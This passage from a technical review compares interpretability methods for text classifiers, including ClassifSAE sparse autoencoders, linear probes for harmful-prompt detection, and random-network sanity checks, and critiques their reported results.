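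$$\mathcal{L} = 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TopK}}$ is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the batch's mean vector, plus a small term that discourages features from becoming permanently inactive.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the cross-entropy of a linear classifier that has to reproduce the language model's predicted category from a small subset of the features. This pushes the features that matter for the task into that subset.
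- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ discourages features that are active on too many texts. With a limit of 10% and a batch of 500 texts, a feature may be active on 50. If it is active on 80, the loss includes its 30 weakest activations.

The autoencoder has twice as many features as the layer has dimensions, and $K$ is 10. Only the task subset counts as concepts, and the researchers aimed for 20.

They tested this on seven transformers, from BERT base with 110 million parameters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets were AG News, IMDB and two collections of tweets, one labelled for offensive language and one for sentiment. They compared it with four baselines: HI-Concept, ConceptSHAP, an ordinary TopK autoencoder, and a statistical technique called independent component analysis (ICA).

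The table gives the results for BERT on AG News. Recovery accuracy is the share of texts that keep their predicted category when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Among texts that activate a concept, the flip rate is the share whose predicted category changes when the researchers set that concept to zero. ConceptSim is the average cosine similarity between texts that activate the same concept, measured with a separate sentence-embedding model.

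| Method | Recovery accuracy | Flip rate | ConceptSim | Share of texts that activate a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 99.8% | 0.6% | 0.063 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 99.6% | 11.4% | 0.123 | 26% |
| HI-Concept | 99.7% | 53.0% | 0.111 | 34% |
| TopK autoencoder | 98.6% | 0.9% | 0.130 | 24% |
| ClassifSAE | 99.1% | 14.3% | 0.157 | 10% |

Le Bail and colleagues conclude that ClassifSAE's concepts are the most interpretable and have the second-largest effect on decisions, after HI-Concept's. Averaged over the datasets, however, ClassifSAE does not rank second in effect for the two largest models. It has the highest flip rate for Llama (17.6%) and the third-highest for Mistral, just behind the ordinary autoencoder.

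HI-Concept's highest flip rates are hard to believe as a description of the classifier. For DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, the average flip rate on AG News was 81%, and each concept was active on 26% of texts. With 20 concepts, a typical text would have about five active ones, and removing almost any one of them would change the category. The category of a news item about Iraq rarely depends on five separate things that all have to be present. More likely, HI-Concept's training encourages the reconstruction network to fail when any input is missing.

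The interpretability claim is also somewhat too strong. Le Bail and colleagues write that ClassifSAE had higher ConceptSim scores for every model-dataset pair, but their detailed tables show another method scoring higher in 6 of the 28 pairs. Three of those are on IMDB, where all the methods score about 0.3. On AG News, ClassifSAE scores highest for all seven models.

ConceptSim favours narrow features. A feature that is active on only a tenth of AG News can be limited to one subtopic, and the loss directly enforces that limit. A feature that responds to half of all software articles can score as well as one that responds to all of them, because ConceptSim does not count the articles a feature misses. The score of the categories themselves would be a useful comparison. ICA's 0.063 is roughly the average similarity of any two AG News items. If two items from different categories had a similarity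 of 0.03, two from the same category would average about 0.16, the same as ClassifSAE's concepts.

The sample concepts suggest that some features are narrower than a category. The researchers labelled each concept by giving GPT-4 the concept's 20 most activating texts and having it produce two keywords. Two of the labels for GPT-J on AG News were "Tech-Corporations" and "Cybersecurity-Spam". These labels come from top-activating texts and were not tested, so they are open to the same doubts as neuron labels.

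A more convincing example is an error by Pythia-1B, which classified a report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball victory over the United States as World instead of Sports. Two active features were associated with Sports, but a third, associated with World, was strongly active. An attribution method traced that activation to "(AFP) AFP", the mark of a news agency. Le Bail and colleagues think this pattern caused the error, probably because it often occurs in World news. Deleting the agency's name from the article or setting the feature to zero would test this directly.

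ClassifSAE also takes little compute to train, because training doesn't run the language model's later layers. For Llama on AG News, training took 14 minutes on one GPU, compared with 84 for HI-Concept. But all the results come from a single random seed, so they don't show whether a second run would find the same concepts.

### Sparse features against linear probes

Good scores for sparse features do not show that the features are useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested them on a practical task, detecting prompts with harmful intent from the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They expected probes on a few sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary linear probes, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

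The opposite happened. On new datasets with new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), the ordinary linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999. A probe on a single sparse feature could not fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar data but clearly worse on the new data, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The gap arose partly because the autoencoder discarded useful information. A linear probe on its reconstruction scored 0.002 lower in AUC on the familiar test set but 0.048 lower on the new data.

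Smith and colleagues offer several possible explanations but can't tell which are right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have missed the relevant ones. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns just as clearly as meaningful ones. The researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower research priority but stress that they don't consider them useless.

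*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared probes across many datasets. Sparse features sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of other methods did not consistently improve results.

Given these results, a concept activation vector is a better choice than sparse features for detecting a concept when one has labelled examples. But a probe needs such examples, so it can't find out which unexpected concepts a classifier uses. Sparse features did help Smith and colleagues with a similar task, finding a flaw in their datasets. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that seemed to respond to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods find such flaws about as well.

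### High scores without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, questioned the interpretability scores. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of the same models with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the right tokens in a text were marked. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores do carry some information, since they fell to about chance when the researchers gave every token a fresh random embedding at each occurrence.

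The features did differ in kind. In every layer of the random copies, most features responded to one or a few particular tokens, while in the trained models they became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds only to the word "software" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders find anything beyond what is in a random network. They also cite contrary results, in which the scores did separate trained single-layer networks from random ones, and sparse autoencoders extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

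The problem could be worse for topic classification, because single words are enough to classify most AG News items. Features of a random network might then get labels such as "software" and "football" and pass the usual tests. The random-network control is worth running on neurons too.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In one version they fixed the feature directions at random values, in another they fixed the encoder, and in a third they let each direction move only slightly, so that its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders. When the researchers used features to edit specific facts, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and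 the normal ones 0.72.

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different direction learned from the data. A similarity of 0.6 reflects a lot of learning, because two random directions in thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

The experiment on artificial data avoids this objection because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth, TopK, on which ClassifSAE is based, recovered 43%. A low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features, and in a news classifier the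 rare concepts would be missed.

### Comparing the three units

| | Neurons | Concept activation vectors | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | probe texts, and a source of labels | texts with and without each concept | many texts without concept labels, then the same as for neurons |
| Extra training | none | one linear classifier per concept | a second network for each layer |
| Dependence on architecture | works best where the layer's axes have a special status, as after a ReLU | any layer that gives a vector of fixed size | the same, but the number of features and the sparsity need adjusting |
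| Intervention | overwrite one number | subtract the component along the direction | set the feature to zero and reconstruct, or subtract its contribution |
| New sources of error | one neuron may mix concepts, or many may share one | the direction may capture other differences between the groups | lost information, missing rare concepts, differences between training runs |

Subtracting a sparse feature's contribution, $h' = h - s_j D_j$, where $D_j$ is the feature's column of $D$, is usually safer than replacing $h$ with a reconstruction. Subtraction keeps the information that the autoencoder failed to capture, so a change in the category can't come from losing that information.

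Sparse features may also have less of an advantage over neurons than their popularity suggests. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that feed-forward layers are almost as interpretable as sparse autoencoders, and Arora and colleagues needed about as many neurons as sparse features to explain subject-verb agreement. The ClassifSAE experiments don't settle this for text classifiers because they didn't include single neurons as a baseline.

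The 64-neuron layer of the AG News classifier would suit a direct comparison between sparse features and neurons. A researcher could train ClassifSAE on it with several different seeds, label the resulting features and the neurons by the same method, and test both sets of labels on the same marked articles, including World news unrelated to Iraq. If an "Iraq" feature appeared in every run and stayed inactive on articles about Indonesia, while all seven neurons with that label responded to both countries, the extra network would have been worth training.
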